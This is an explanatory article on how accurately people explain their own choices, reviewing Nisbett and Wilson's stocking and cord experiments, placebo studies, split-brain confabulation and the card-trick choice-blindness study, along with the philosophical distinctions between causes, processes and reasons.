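# How accurately people explain themselves, and what reasoning does with explanations

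## What counts as an accurate explanation of oneself

A self-explanation is a person's own account of why they chose, judged or answered as they did. (Teachers also use the word for a study technique, explaining a text to oneself while reading, which is a different subject.) People give self-explanations when asked why they took a job or why they like a neighbour, and social scientists ask for them too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) lists investigators who had asked people why they married, divorced, moved house or sought out a psychoanalyst, then argues that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind such choices.

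Their article became a standard reference and had been cited 2,633 times by May 2006. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), who took that count from a citation index, complained in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* that hardly anyone had tried to improve on the original experiments. More recently, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* that people often know how they made one common kind of choice. Some of this disagreement is about facts, and some arises because people use the word "why" to ask for several different things.

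### Cause, process, reason and justification

Suppose a woman looks through four raincoats on a shop rail and buys the one on the far right. When a friend asks why she chose it, she says the seams are taped, so it won't leak.

Her answer justifies the purchase well, since the seams are taped and she cycles to work in the rain. But suppose all four coats have taped seams. The seams may then explain why she bought a coat of this kind, but not why she chose this one over the other three. Suppose also that she chose it because it hung at the end of the rail, and would have bought a different coat if the shop had hung them in a different order. Then her answer, though a good justification, is a false report of why she chose this coat. Nisbett and Wilson found this kind of effect with four identical pairs of stockings.

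Her friend could have been asking for any of four things. The cause of the choice is whatever made the difference, here the coat's place on the rail, and it need not be something she would consider relevant. The process is the steps that led from looking to buying. Perhaps she went from left to right, compared each coat with the one before, and kept the latest if she found no fault in it. The reason she acted on is the consideration she based her decision on. A justification is any consideration that counts in favour of buying the coat, whether or not she thought of it.

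Philosophers have worked most on the difference between the reason a person acts on (the "motivating" reason) and the reason that justifies the act (the "normative" reason). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates it with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason to introduce it and may also be her reason. If she is corrupt, her reason may instead be that her husband owns a low-sugar drinks company. The obesity argument is equally good in both cases, and she could give it just as fluently.

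A person can therefore have a reason for doing something, and sincerely accept it, but do it for a different reason. The philosopher Donald Davidson emphasised this point in 1963. Someone may have two reasons to vacuum the house early, that she will have no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but act on only one of them. Something must make it true that she vacuumed because of that reason and not the other, and Davidson concluded that the reasons people act on are causes of what they do. If he was right, a person who misreports the reason she acted on also misreports a cause of her action.

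The reverse of the raincoat case also occurs. Othello kills Desdemona because he falsely believes that she has been unfaithful. If he gives her infidelity as his reason, he correctly reports the consideration that motivated him, but he has no justification for killing her.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper on the stocking study, argues that psychologists have been less careful about separating cause from process. Sceptics have expected people to be able to introspect the causes of a decision, it argues, when the proper object of introspection is the deciding itself. On this view, the raincoat buyer could know perfectly well how she deliberated without knowing that the right-hand position influenced her. That seems a fair objection to anyone who concludes from her missing a cause that she cannot observe her own thinking. Her answer was still wrong, though, because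 her friend wanted to know what led her to choose that coat.

### Terms for true and false accounts

An accurate self-explanation, which machine learning researchers call "faithful", gives the actual cause of the behaviour. A plausible one sounds right to a listener. The raincoat answer is plausible but inaccurate. "I took it because it was on the right" would have been accurate, though most people would have thought it was a joke.

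Confabulation is sincerely giving a false or ungrounded account. The word is familiar from clinical work with patients who have memory disorders such as Korsakoff's syndrome. Johansson and colleagues point out that what these patients say is often so far from everyday reality that anyone can check it and find it wrong. Nobody can check the raincoat buyer's explanation that way. She isn't lying either, because she believes what she says. The definition includes "ungrounded" accounts because a person with no evidence about what moved her may still be right by luck.

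A post-hoc explanation is one that somebody constructs after the decision. Many people hear "post-hoc" as a polite word for "false", which is a mistake. A man who sets out for the supermarket on a Saturday and finds himself outside his office concludes that habit took him there. He worked that out afterwards, and he is very probably right. (Computer scientists meet the same issue when they distinguish a model whose working a person can follow from one that a second method explains after the fact.)

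Rationalization is a narrower term for constructing, after acting, the beliefs and desires that would have made the act reasonable. If the raincoat buyer didn't think about seams until her friend asked, she rationalized. The man outside his office did not rationalize, because habit doesn't make his trip look reasonable.

Introspective access is knowledge of one's own mental process by a route that an outside observer does not have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection requires, at a minimum, that the resulting beliefs concern one's own mind. The man outside his office meets that condition, but he formed his belief from evidence that any passenger could have used, so the definition must also specify the route. Morris and colleagues compare hearing a song in your head with inferring that a song must be in your head because you have been humming it.

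Even Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people have a great deal of private knowledge about their sensations, plans, personal history and what they are attending to. They called all this "content" and denied only that people have direct access to "process". The distinction is hard to maintain. When an acquaintance of theirs was asked how he had just remembered his mother's maiden name, he replied that he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. Nisbett and Wilson counted the uncle as an intermediate result and asked, in effect, how he had remembered the uncle. The same question could be repeated for many further answers. The psychologist Peter White, whom Johansson and colleagues quote, objected that nobody had yet established a valid distinction between a process and its products.

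Describing an experience is also a different task from explaining it. In *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, Hurlburt (1990) trained people to describe whatever they were aware of when a beep sounded, and deliberately did not ask them why they were having that experience. Someone might describe her experiences well and still be very bad at naming the causes of her choices.

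### How an experimenter can know the true answer

To score a self-explanation, an experimenter needs to find out what caused the behaviour without relying on the participant's word. Researchers have found three ways to do this, and each gives a different kind of knowledge.

One way to test people's explanations is to vary a possible influence on their choices at random. For example, a shop could shuffle four raincoats before each customer comes in. If customers still take the right-hand coat much more than a quarter of the time, the quality of the coats can't explain why, because over many customers each coat hangs in each position about equally often. The experimenter then asks customers why they chose as they did and whether the position mattered.

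Random assignment gives strong evidence that the influence was real, but only for the group as a whole. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, a planted cue doubled the frequency of certain answers, from 10% to 20% on average. At those rates, roughly half of the cued people who gave such an answer would have given it anyway. No one can tell which ones, so a participant who denies that the cue affected her may be correct.

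The method has other gaps, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. The planted influence may have been necessary for the response but not sufficient, so a participant who names another factor may be right that it mattered more. People may also deny an influence because admitting it would make them look silly. The method therefore shows more reliably that people overlooked a cause than that they invented one. To test for invention, an experimenter can plant something that turns out to have no effect and see whether people say it had one. Even then, an average effect of zero could hide opposite effects on different people.

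Johansson and colleagues used sleight of hand to test individual answers. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. On some trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs and then asked the participant to explain a choice they had not made. When the participant does not notice the swap, the experimenter knows that features found only in the face now on the table cannot have produced that participant's choice on that trial.

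A swap doesn't show what produced the original choice. A remark such as "I like big eyes" might be true of both faces, and might even be the real reason the person chose the original face. A false account of a swapped choice also doesn't prove that accounts of ordinary choices are false. Johansson and colleagues wanted the swapped reports mainly for comparison, because earlier researchers had argued about confabulation in healthy people without being able to say what a genuine report should look like. The swapped reports are known to describe choices nobody made, so researchers can compare them with reports of ordinary choices. If the two sets look alike, that suggests the ordinary reports may be confabulated too, though similar sentences can have different origins.

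The third approach is to watch a person choose many times and fit a model to the choices. Morris and colleagues had each participant make 100 choices between two homes to rent, or two films, with nine attributes apiece. In the textbook model a person gives every option a value

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each x is the option's standing on one attribute (size, say, or traffic nearby) and each w is the weight that this person puts on it, and then tends to choose the option with the higher V. Fitting the model means finding the weights that best reproduce the person's actual choices. Participants separately report the weights they think they used, and the researchers compare the two lists.

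The result depends on whether the model matches how people actually choose. People often take short cuts, such as looking at one attribute and ignoring the other eight. Morris and colleagues fitted models of these short cuts as well as the full sum, and found that only 40% of their participants used the full sum. Studies from the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everybody did, so some of the poor self-knowledge they found may have been the researchers' error about how people were choosing. To test their procedure, Morris and colleagues simulated choosers with known weights and methods, and the procedure recovered both.

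A fitted model describes a policy over many choices and cannot give the cause of any one of them. It covers only the attributes on the experimenter's list. It also infers process from output, and different processes can be hard to tell apart when they produce similar choices. For example, a person who looks only at size and a person who gives size nearly all the weight will choose the same option in each pair unless the other attributes together outweigh the difference in size.

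So a person could do badly by one standard and well by another. The raincoat buyer who doesn't know that position affected her choice might still report correctly that, across a hundred coats, she cares twice as much about weight as about colour.

### Comparing people with outside observers

Even when an account is accurate, how the person arrived at it is a separate question. In an example from Nisbett and Wilson, a stranger walks up to a man and hits him. Asked later whether he likes the stranger, the man says no, because the stranger hit him. He is right, but any bystander would have given the same explanation.

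They therefore proposed a stricter test of awareness than correctness. A report counts as evidence of introspective access only if it is more accurate than the reports of observers who are given a general description of the situation and the response. A participant can draw on common beliefs about what moves people, his own visible behaviour, private facts about himself, and perhaps direct access to the process. Observers have the common beliefs and whatever evidence about the behaviour the experimenter gives them. If they do as well as the participants, those materials are enough to produce reports of that quality, and there is no need to suppose that the participants used anything else. The participants' reports may still be accurate, like that of the man who was hit.

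A tie does not prove that introspective access is absent. When the cause is obvious, everyone will score near the top, which leaves participants no room to do better. White argued that one cannot assume any simple relation between having access and reporting accurately. According to Johansson and colleagues, difficulties of this kind brought the early research to a standstill.

When participants explain themselves more accurately than observers do, they may be remembering past reactions rather than inspecting the present one. A man may know that he generally loathes strangers who slap him on the back, for example, and so explain his reaction better than an observer could. The fairest comparison gives observers as much information and incentive as possible. Nisbett and Wilson's definition requires only that observers get a general description, whereas Morris and colleagues showed their observers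 every choice the other person had made and paid them for accuracy. This rules out the explanation that participants learn how they weigh factors only by watching themselves choose. Other rival explanations remain, because no observer can know the participant's whole past.

Nisbett and Wilson also suggested a version that needs no separate observers. A researcher asks a stockbroker what weights he gives to earnings and growth, and what weights he thinks a fellow stockbroker gives them. If his guesses about the other stockbroker predict his own decisions as well as his report about himself does, he is probably repeating what stockbrokers learn.

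There is plenty of evidence that people confabulate, and plenty that they know themselves fairly well. *People confabulate with high confidence* presents both as findings that a single account might reconcile. It is therefore more useful to ask when people's explanations of themselves are accurate than whether people know why they do things. Nisbett and Wilson thought these explanations are accurate when the real influence is noticeable and also seems like a plausible cause of the effect, a claim that cases can support or refute. If the reasons people give so readily are often wrong about what moved them, there is also the question of what reasoning is for. One answer, from Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's argumentative theory, is that people reason mainly to give reasons to others and to judge the reasons others give them.

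## Nisbett and Wilson's experiments on unnoticed influences

In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson drew their evidence partly from older experiments and partly from a series of small studies of their own. For these studies, they looked for situations in which people would be wrong about what had influenced them, and they admitted that they were bad at finding them. Most of the things they expected to influence people did not influence them, while many of the things they expected to be irrelevant did. They were no better at predicting what would influence their participants than the participants were at reporting what had.

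### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known of these studies began as a failed attempt to manipulate the smell of clothes on display. In what they presented as a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson asked passers-by which of four garments was the best quality, and why. In one version, 378 people judged four different nightgowns, and in the other, 52 people judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings.

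In both versions, people chose the right-hand garment more often than chance would predict. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, quote the full figures for the stockings, which Wilson and Nisbett published in 1978. From left to right, the four pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, which is 6, 9, 16 and 21 of the 52 people. If position made no difference, numbers this uneven would occur by chance in between 1% and 2% of surveys.

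Nobody mentioned position when explaining a choice. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have affected the choice, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried look, as if they had misheard the question or thought the interviewer was mad.

Later researchers have often found position effects, but not always the same one. In a series of experiments, Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006), in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, found the right-hand preference in only one spatial arrangement. According to Nakajima and colleagues, another team found it with athletic socks, but only among passers-by who were short of time. In Californian supermarkets that stocked a product in four rows, shoppers took 71% of the items from the middle two. Nakajima and colleagues repeated that survey in Japan and found a preference for the right, though a weaker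 one than in the stocking study. Of 616 items, 181 came from the right-most row and 127 from the left-most. Carney and Banaji (2012), in *First Is Best*, found that people more often chose the first of two products shown in quick succession. Position therefore often affects choices between equivalent things, but the right-hand preference is not reliable, and neither is the size of the margin in the stocking study, which came from 52 people.

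It is also unclear why an item's position would affect people's choices. In 2009, Nakajima and other colleagues ran an experiment in which they used a pretext to strap a blood-pressure cuff to one of each participant's arms, which led participants to pick goods off a shelf with a particular hand. Those who used their right hand took 62% of their items from the right-most row, and those who used their left took 63% from the left-most. Position may have mattered in this experiment only because some items were easier to reach.

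Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, raise a similar doubt about the stockings. They point out that position was correlated with choice but may not have been what shoppers responded to. Shoppers may have followed the same left-to-right rule as the raincoat buyer, switching to the next pair if it was as good as the last. With four equal pairs, that rule leads to the rightmost one without the shopper ever considering position. (Nisbett and Wilson had suggested something similar, a habit of shopping around before settling.) A shopper who used the rule and denied that position influenced her would have been right about her own thinking, and the interviewer would have asked her about the wrong thing.

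The objection doesn't explain her other answer. If she was following the rule, she could have said that the pairs seemed equally good and that she took the last. Shoppers instead credited the quality of the chosen pair. The interviewer's question encouraged this answer, since it asked which pair was the best quality, not which one they would like to have. Some shoppers may also really have thought that the last pair felt finer, and picked it for that reason. Like Othello, such a shopper would have correctly reported the belief that moved her, though the belief was false, without knowing why the last pair seemed finer. The study can't distinguish her from a shopper who picked a pair first and thought of the fineness afterwards.

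### Maier's two cords

The psychologist Norman Maier published an experiment in 1931 that avoids some of these difficulties. As Nisbett and Wilson retell it, two cords hung from the ceiling of a room that also contained poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords. Participants had to tie the ends of the cords together, but nobody holding one cord could reach the other. They easily found some solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and after each one Maier asked for a different way.

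Most people could not find the solution Maier wanted, which was to tie a weight to one cord, swing it like a pendulum, and catch it while holding the other cord. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier, who had been wandering around the room, casually set one of the cords swinging. The person then typically found the solution within 45 seconds.

Maier immediately asked participants how the idea had come to them. A typical reply was "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor said he had thought of swinging across a river and had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of the participants mentioned the hint.

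Maier had also found that twirling a weight on a cord did not help people solve the problem. He showed some participants this useless hint before he gave them the real one. All of them said afterwards that the twirling weight had helped, and denied that the swaying cord had. This casts doubt even on the reports of the third of participants who named the right hint. They may have remembered its effect, or they may only have thought it a likely explanation, as the others thought the twirling weight was.

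This seems to be better evidence that particular people missed a real influence than the stockings experiment was. They had been stuck for minutes and then solved the problem in seconds, so probably few of them were about to solve it anyway. But this was only one kind of problem, a spatial one, and Nisbett and Wilson conceded that people may find spatial reasoning especially hard to put into words.

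### The pills

Nisbett had seen the same failure to mention an influence in two earlier experiments on attribution, the process by which people decide what is causing their own feelings and behaviour. In work he did with Stanley Schachter in 1966, participants took electric shocks of increasing strength. The experimenters first gave some of them a placebo and said it would cause palpitations, uneven breathing, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach. Electric shocks cause these symptoms too. The experimenters expected people to blame the pill for the symptoms, conclude that the shocks were not so bad, and tolerate more. These participants tolerated four times as much current as those who could blame only the shocks.

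When an interviewer asked participants why they had taken so much electric shock, they typically said they didn't know or pointed to something in their past. One said he had built radios at 13 or 14 and might have got used to shocks then. Only 3 of 12 reported blaming the pill for their symptoms. After hearing the full hypothesis, participants typically said it was interesting and that many other people probably would think that way, but that they had not.

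The nine people who did not report blaming the pill may have been right, since nobody had independent evidence that this, rather than some other process, was what allowed people to take more current. Nisbett and Wilson answered that, whatever the process, the experiment traced the difference in current to what people had heard about the pill, and people left the pill out of their explanations altogether. That is a good answer as long as the difference is real.

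In the second experiment, which Nisbett ran with Michael Storms in 1970, people with insomnia recorded when they went to bed and when they fell asleep. After two nights they began taking a placebo fifteen minutes before bed. The experimenters told one group that the pill would make them alert and speed up their hearts. They expected this group to fall asleep sooner, because they would blame the pill, rather than their worries, for their restlessness. They told another group that the pill would calm them, and expected them to lie awake longer, because people who still felt restless after a calming pill would infer that their worries must be very bad. The first group reported falling asleep 28% quicker, the second group reported taking 42% longer, and a control group did not change. Participants explained the difference by saying that they always slept better later in the week, that an exam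 was over, or that things were improving with a girlfriend. They insisted that they had forgotten about the pills after taking them.

Two teams tried to repeat this and could not. Kellogg and Baron, in *Attribution theory, insomnia, and the reverse placebo effect* (1975), studied 42 insomniacs using a measure of sleep they considered more accurate. The group they treated like the original "alertness" group did not fall asleep sooner, but showed an ordinary placebo reaction. Bootzin, Herman and Nicassio, in *The power of suggestion* (1976), studied 48 insomniacs, found that the pills had whatever effect the experimenters suggested, and questioned whether the reverse effect was reliable. Nisbett and Wilson mentioned neither result when they discussed the insomnia study in 1977. Wilson and Linville, in *Improving the academic performance of college freshmen* (1982), acknowledged a controversy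 over how far the finding generalised.

If the pills did not help anyone sleep, the participants who said so explained their sleep accurately, and the exam or the girlfriend may really have made the difference. The original measure is also awkward, because the evidence that people could not report a pill's effect on their sleep came from their own reports of how long they took to fall asleep. The insomnia study should therefore carry little weight.

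### Influences that people invented

Nisbett and Wilson also found that people reported influences that apparently had no effect. They gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Ratings of the versions' emotional impact differed by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, yet 86% of the students who had read about the crib said it had made the passage more moving. In another study, a power saw ran in the hall while students watched a documentary. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

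Adair and Spinner, in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), argue that Nisbett and Wilson's data do not hold up under an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues from which participants work out what the experimenter expects. In the film study, the experimenter apologised for the noise and then asked whether it had affected the ratings, so a student might well have said yes out of politeness. But the experimenter made the same apology to students who had watched a badly focused picture, and only 27% of them said that the poor focus had lowered a rating. An apology alone evidently does not make most people report an influence. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that expectations might have contributed to both studies. Maier's decoy is probably the better evidence that people invent explanations, since nobody told his participants that the twirling weight was important.

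### Shared theories of what causes what

Nisbett and Wilson thought the mistaken answers followed a pattern. They argued that when a person is asked why she did something, she looks for something in the situation that would plausibly make someone respond that way and names it, rather than consulting a memory of the process. If the questioner suggests an influence, she judges whether that sort of thing could have that sort of effect and answers yes or no accordingly.

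People get their ideas about which causes are plausible mostly from those around them. These include explicit rules, such as that drivers stop because the light is changing, and common assumptions, such as that people are pleased when someone gives them flowers. People may also notice patterns in their own lives, as when a golfer notices that he is always grouchy after a bad round. If they have no theory, they name a cause that resembles the effect. Nisbett and Wilson explained Maier's decoy this way, because twirling a weight on a cord resembles tying a weight to a cord and so seems like a reason for doing it.

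Nisbett and Wilson gave the example of a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may have concluded this by asking himself why people in general enjoy parties. He would need private information only to check that his worst enemies weren't there.

On this theory, the same method produces true or false reports, depending on whether the real cause is noticeable and plausible. People should be especially bad at noticing the effects of order, position, events that didn't happen, and small causes with large results. Insomniacs, for example, blamed stress or neurosis for their sleeplessness and overlooked an overheated bedroom.

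Experience also does little to correct these explanations. An insomniac who blames stress can always find some in his life, and if he sleeps well during a very stressful week, he can decide that the stress exhausted him.

The theory can also explain reports that get cause and effect backwards. Students watched one of two interviews with a teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one and rigid and distrustful in the other, but his looks and accent were the same. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students who disliked him denied that this had affected their view of his accent, and said instead that the accent had made them like him less. The theory can account for this because an irritating accent sounds like a reason for disliking someone, but not the other way round.

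### The job applicant and the observers

If people explain themselves by working out what is plausible, outsiders should be able to explain them just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details independently: whether the file described the applicant as physically attractive, whether it gave her superb academic credentials, whether it said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether it said she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her.

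Each reader rated how much she liked the applicant and how intelligent, sympathetic and flexible the applicant seemed. She then said how each detail had influenced each rating. Observers, who had not read any file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her. To calculate the true average effect of a detail such as the coffee, the experimenters took the average rating from readers whose file mentioned it and subtracted the average from the other readers.

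The table gives the correlations Nisbett and Wilson report. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Rating | Readers' reports compared with true effects | Readers' reports compared with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |

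Readers accurately reported what influenced their ratings of intelligence, where everybody knows what should count. Observers were accurate too, and their predictions correlated .98 with the true effects. For the other three ratings, readers and observers agreed with each other and were about equally wrong. Nisbett and Wilson thought it highly unlikely that the two groups had reached such similar answers in different ways.

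The accuracy figures are uncertain because each correlation compares averages for only five details. With five points, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of .14 runs from about −.85 to .91. So Nisbett and Wilson claimed more than the data could support when they called accuracy on these three ratings "literally nil". Averaging can also hide accurate reports. Suppose clumsiness makes one reader like a person more and another like the person less, and each reader knows how it affects her. Both reports would be right, but they would cancel out in the average, and so would the effects.

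In a 1978 reply, *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, Smith and Miller argued that Nisbett and his associates had used the wrong statistical tests in several studies. When they reanalysed the applicant data, they found clear evidence that people did have access to their own cognitive processes. The result of the one experiment that Nisbett and Wilson presented as a test of their theory is therefore disputed.

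The agreement between readers and observers could also reflect demand characteristics. To check for these, researchers sometimes describe an experiment to people who have not taken part and ask how they would respond. If the outsiders give the same answers as the participants, the participants may just have been giving the expected ones. Nisbett and Wilson took the same kind of agreement as evidence that people lack access to their own mental processes, and Adair and Spinner objected that this confounds tests of the hypothesis.

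How accurately observers predict also depends on what the experimenter gives them. Kuehberger and colleagues found that people could correctly predict the right-hand preference if they had enough to help them imagine the situation. Evidently, some people can think of position as an influence, and testing observers who read only a summary may underestimate what people can work out.

### Could any result refute the theory?

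Smith and Miller complained, understandably, that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in an unfalsifiable way. If people misreport an influence, that supports the position. If people and observers both report it correctly, Nisbett and Wilson can say that both used a shared theory that happened to be right. If people do better than observers, Nisbett and Wilson can credit private facts, such as how the person reacted last time or what she was paying attention to, and they listed several such facts in advance.

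This seems right as a criticism of the claim that people have no direct access to their mental processes. It is less damaging to the theory about plausibility, which predicted that participants would generally be no more accurate than observers. That prediction could have turned out to be false, and Morris and colleagues have since tested it with much better-informed observers.

White tried to refute the theory more directly in 1980. He proposed that people report more accurately when they remember the events that made up the process. Remembering those events should make no difference if people are only judging plausibility. *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalysed his data and found no evidence for his proposal. In his 1988 review, *Knowing More About What We Can Tell*, White discussed introspective access and the accuracy of causal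 reports as separate matters. His point that one does not simply follow from the other does not depend on the disputed data.

### Group effects and individual denials

Smith and Miller also objected that Nisbett and Wilson defined causes in a way that meant participants could not observe them. In an experiment, the effect of a hint is a difference between people who received it and people who did not. Each participant is in only one group and cannot observe what she would have done in the other.

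Suppose 20 out of 100 people solve a puzzle without help, and 50 out of 100 similar people solve it after a hint. If the hint hinders nobody, it made the difference for 30 of the 50 solvers. The other 20 would have solved the puzzle anyway, so they may be right to deny that the hint helped, unless it got them there sooner. If all 50 deny that it helped, at least 30 are mistaken, but nobody can tell which. If exactly 30 say it helped, the total is right, but some of those 30 may be people it did not help.

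The assumption that the hint hindered nobody also matters. If the hint had helped 40 people and confused 10 who would otherwise have succeeded, the totals would still be 20 and 50, but 40 of the 50 solvers would owe their success to the hint.

Nisbett and Wilson did a subtraction like this in the study where a planted cue doubled the frequency of certain answers. The cues were word pairs that students had memorised. Memorising "ocean" and "moon", for example, made them more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The students explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. They almost never mentioned the word pair, although nearly all of them could remember it. When the experimenters asked about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers.

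For each of the eight target words, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number whom the cue had influenced. The results ranged from 0% to 244%. At 0%, none of the students whom the cue had influenced reported it. At 244%, if the estimate is correct, more than half of the students who reported an influence must have been wrong.

### Missing a cause and knowing a process

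In *Telling Just What We Know*, Renero argues that sceptics about introspection have confused the causes of a decision with the act of deciding, and have also confused introspection with reasoning about a decision or looking back on it. Asking shoppers "why" does invite that kind of reasoning. A shopper who answered badly might have done much better if someone had asked her what she was comparing while she was still choosing.

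Nisbett and Wilson were more careful here than some of their readers. They said that their studies did not show that people could never be accurate about these processes. To show that, they thought, an experimenter would have to interrupt the process as it happened, warn people to attend to it and coach them in introspection. Their own participants had answered seconds or minutes later, without any warning. (Researchers who ask people to think aloud while they work avoid most of that delay.)

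A philosopher raises a different objection in a commentary published with the article by Newell and Shanks. When four pairs of stockings are identical, shoppers have no good reason to prefer one, so any reason they give is bound to be wrong. The philosopher argues that testing introspection this way is like testing colour vision in the dark. People might report their reasons reliably when they have them, and guess when they don't.

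This is a strong objection to generalising from the stocking experiment. It has less force against Maier's experiment, where the pendulum was a good solution and the swaying cord had helped people to see it. It also doesn't explain why students who remembered a word pair failed to mention it. Sher and Winkielman (2014), also replying to Newell and Shanks, agree that the evidence for unconscious influences is only as good as the measures of what people can report. But they think that Newell and Shanks understate this evidence, and that the way the mind is organised makes it likely that people can sometimes think something without being able to report it.

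On balance, the experiments give good evidence that people can notice an influence, respond to it and remember it, yet still leave it out when they explain what they did. They do not show that people never know how they reached a decision. To test that, an experimenter would have to study people who had a reason for what they did, and know what the reason was. The commentator thought this would be very difficult to arrange, and that it is much easier to set up a situation where the person has to be wrong.

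## Reasons given for choices that were not made

Some of the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings were probably wrong, but nobody could say which ones. An experimenter needs tighter control over the cause of a behavior to know that a particular person has given a false reason for it. Researchers have achieved this with patients who had surgery to cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, and with healthy people deceived by a card trick.

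### Split-brain patients

The brain's two hemispheres exchange information mainly through a bundle of nerve fibres called the corpus callosum. Surgeons have cut it in some people with severe epilepsy to stop seizures spreading from one hemisphere to the other. Each hemisphere receives visual information from the opposite side of the point a person is looking at, and mainly controls the opposite hand. In daily life these patients move their eyes, so both hemispheres receive much the same information. In a laboratory, researchers can send a picture to only one hemisphere. In most people, speech depends on the left hemisphere.

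LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga did this with a boy they call P.S., who had the operation in January 1976 (*A Divided Mind*, 1977). He sat about a metre from a screen and looked at a dot in the centre. They projected words to the left or right of the dot for 100 to 150 milliseconds, too briefly for anyone to look at them directly.

P.S. could not name a word that appeared on the left of the screen, but he could respond to it. In one test the examiner asked him what "blank" he would pick, and the word "job" appeared on the left. P.S. spelled "automobile race" with Scrabble letters, mostly using his left hand. When someone asked him aloud shortly afterwards what he would like to do for a living, he said he guessed he would be a draftsman.

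In their best-known test with P.S., Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux flashed a chicken's claw on the right, so that it reached his left hemisphere, and a snow scene on the left, so that it reached his right. He then pointed to the cards, from a set in full view, that went best with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked why his left hand was pointing to the shovel, he immediately answered that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed, according to *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject*, a summary of Gazzaniga's 1998 account.

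His answer was plausible but almost certainly false, because his left hand had gone to the shovel in response to the snow scene. No information about the snow had reached the hemisphere he needed for speech, so he could hardly have mentioned it. He could have said that he didn't know, but instead he gave a reason that connected the claw and the shovel, the two things he could talk about.

Gazzaniga proposed that a system in the left hemisphere, which he called the "interpreter", constantly constructs explanations for a person's actions, including those that began elsewhere in the brain. Discover's *The last of the split brain patients* repeats one of his favourite examples. He flashed the word "smile" to a patient's right hemisphere and "face" to the left, and the patient drew a smiling face. When asked why, the patient asked whether Gazzaniga would have preferred a sad one.

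These answers show that some patients produced a ready explanation when they lacked the relevant information. They are weaker evidence that the left hemisphere specialises in explaining. Most split-brain patients can speak only with the left hemisphere, so any explanation they give aloud will depend on it, however good the right hemisphere might be at making up explanations. It is also hard to generalise from these patients to everyone else, because in a person with an intact corpus callosum, information about the snow scene would have reached both hemispheres.

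The hypothesis also rests on very few people. According to Discover, researchers have done most of their studies on a dozen or so patients. P.S. was unusual even among them. At about age two he had severe convulsions that began in the left hemisphere, and his right hemisphere supported more language than anyone had observed in another split-brain patient. LeDoux and colleagues warned that he showed what can exist in a right hemisphere, not necessarily what normally exists there. Myers (1984) thought split-brain patients probably do represent the normal brain if they had the operation well after language and other functions had settled in their usual hemispheres, and had no other significant damage. But long-term epilepsy may have altered how their brains worked, and P.S.'s began early.

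More recent work casts some doubt on the idea that the two hemispheres are isolated in these patients. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could indicate where something had appeared on either side of a screen, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. The patients could not compare a picture on one side with a picture on the other. Gazzaniga and others replied that patients may learn to pick up cues from their own small movements. Whoever is right, researchers need to check whether a patient can talk about what appeared on the left. LeDoux and colleagues did this in the spelling test, where P.S. could never name the hidden word. The 2017 findings count against treating the patient as two people, one who acts and another who comments, but they don't make the chicken-shed answer any more accurate.

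### The card trick

Johansson, Hall and colleagues used sleight of hand to find false explanations in healthy people (*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, 2005). They told 120 people that the study was about choice and facial attractiveness, and that they would sometimes ask people to give reasons for their choices.

The experimenter held up two cards, each with a photograph of a woman's face. Depending on the group, participants could look for two seconds, five seconds, or as long as they liked. They then pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter laid the cards face down and slid one across the table. The participant picked it up and said why they had chosen it.

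On some trials, the experimenter had hidden a second card with the other face behind each visible one. He slid the hidden card across and covered the original with his sleeve. The participant lost sight of the photographs for about two seconds and ended up holding the face they had rejected.

Each person saw 15 pairs of faces. The swaps came at the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs, and participants also explained three choices that the experimenter had not swapped. The researchers excluded two people who immediately saw how the trick worked because the experimenter performed it badly, which left 118 people and 354 swaps.

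Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Afterwards the researchers asked them what they had thought of the experiment, then whether anything had seemed odd. Finally, they told participants about the trick and asked if they had noticed anything like it. Those who said yes could look through their photographs for the swapped ones. Counting everyone who found a swapped photograph, even if they also picked wrong ones, raised the total to 26%.

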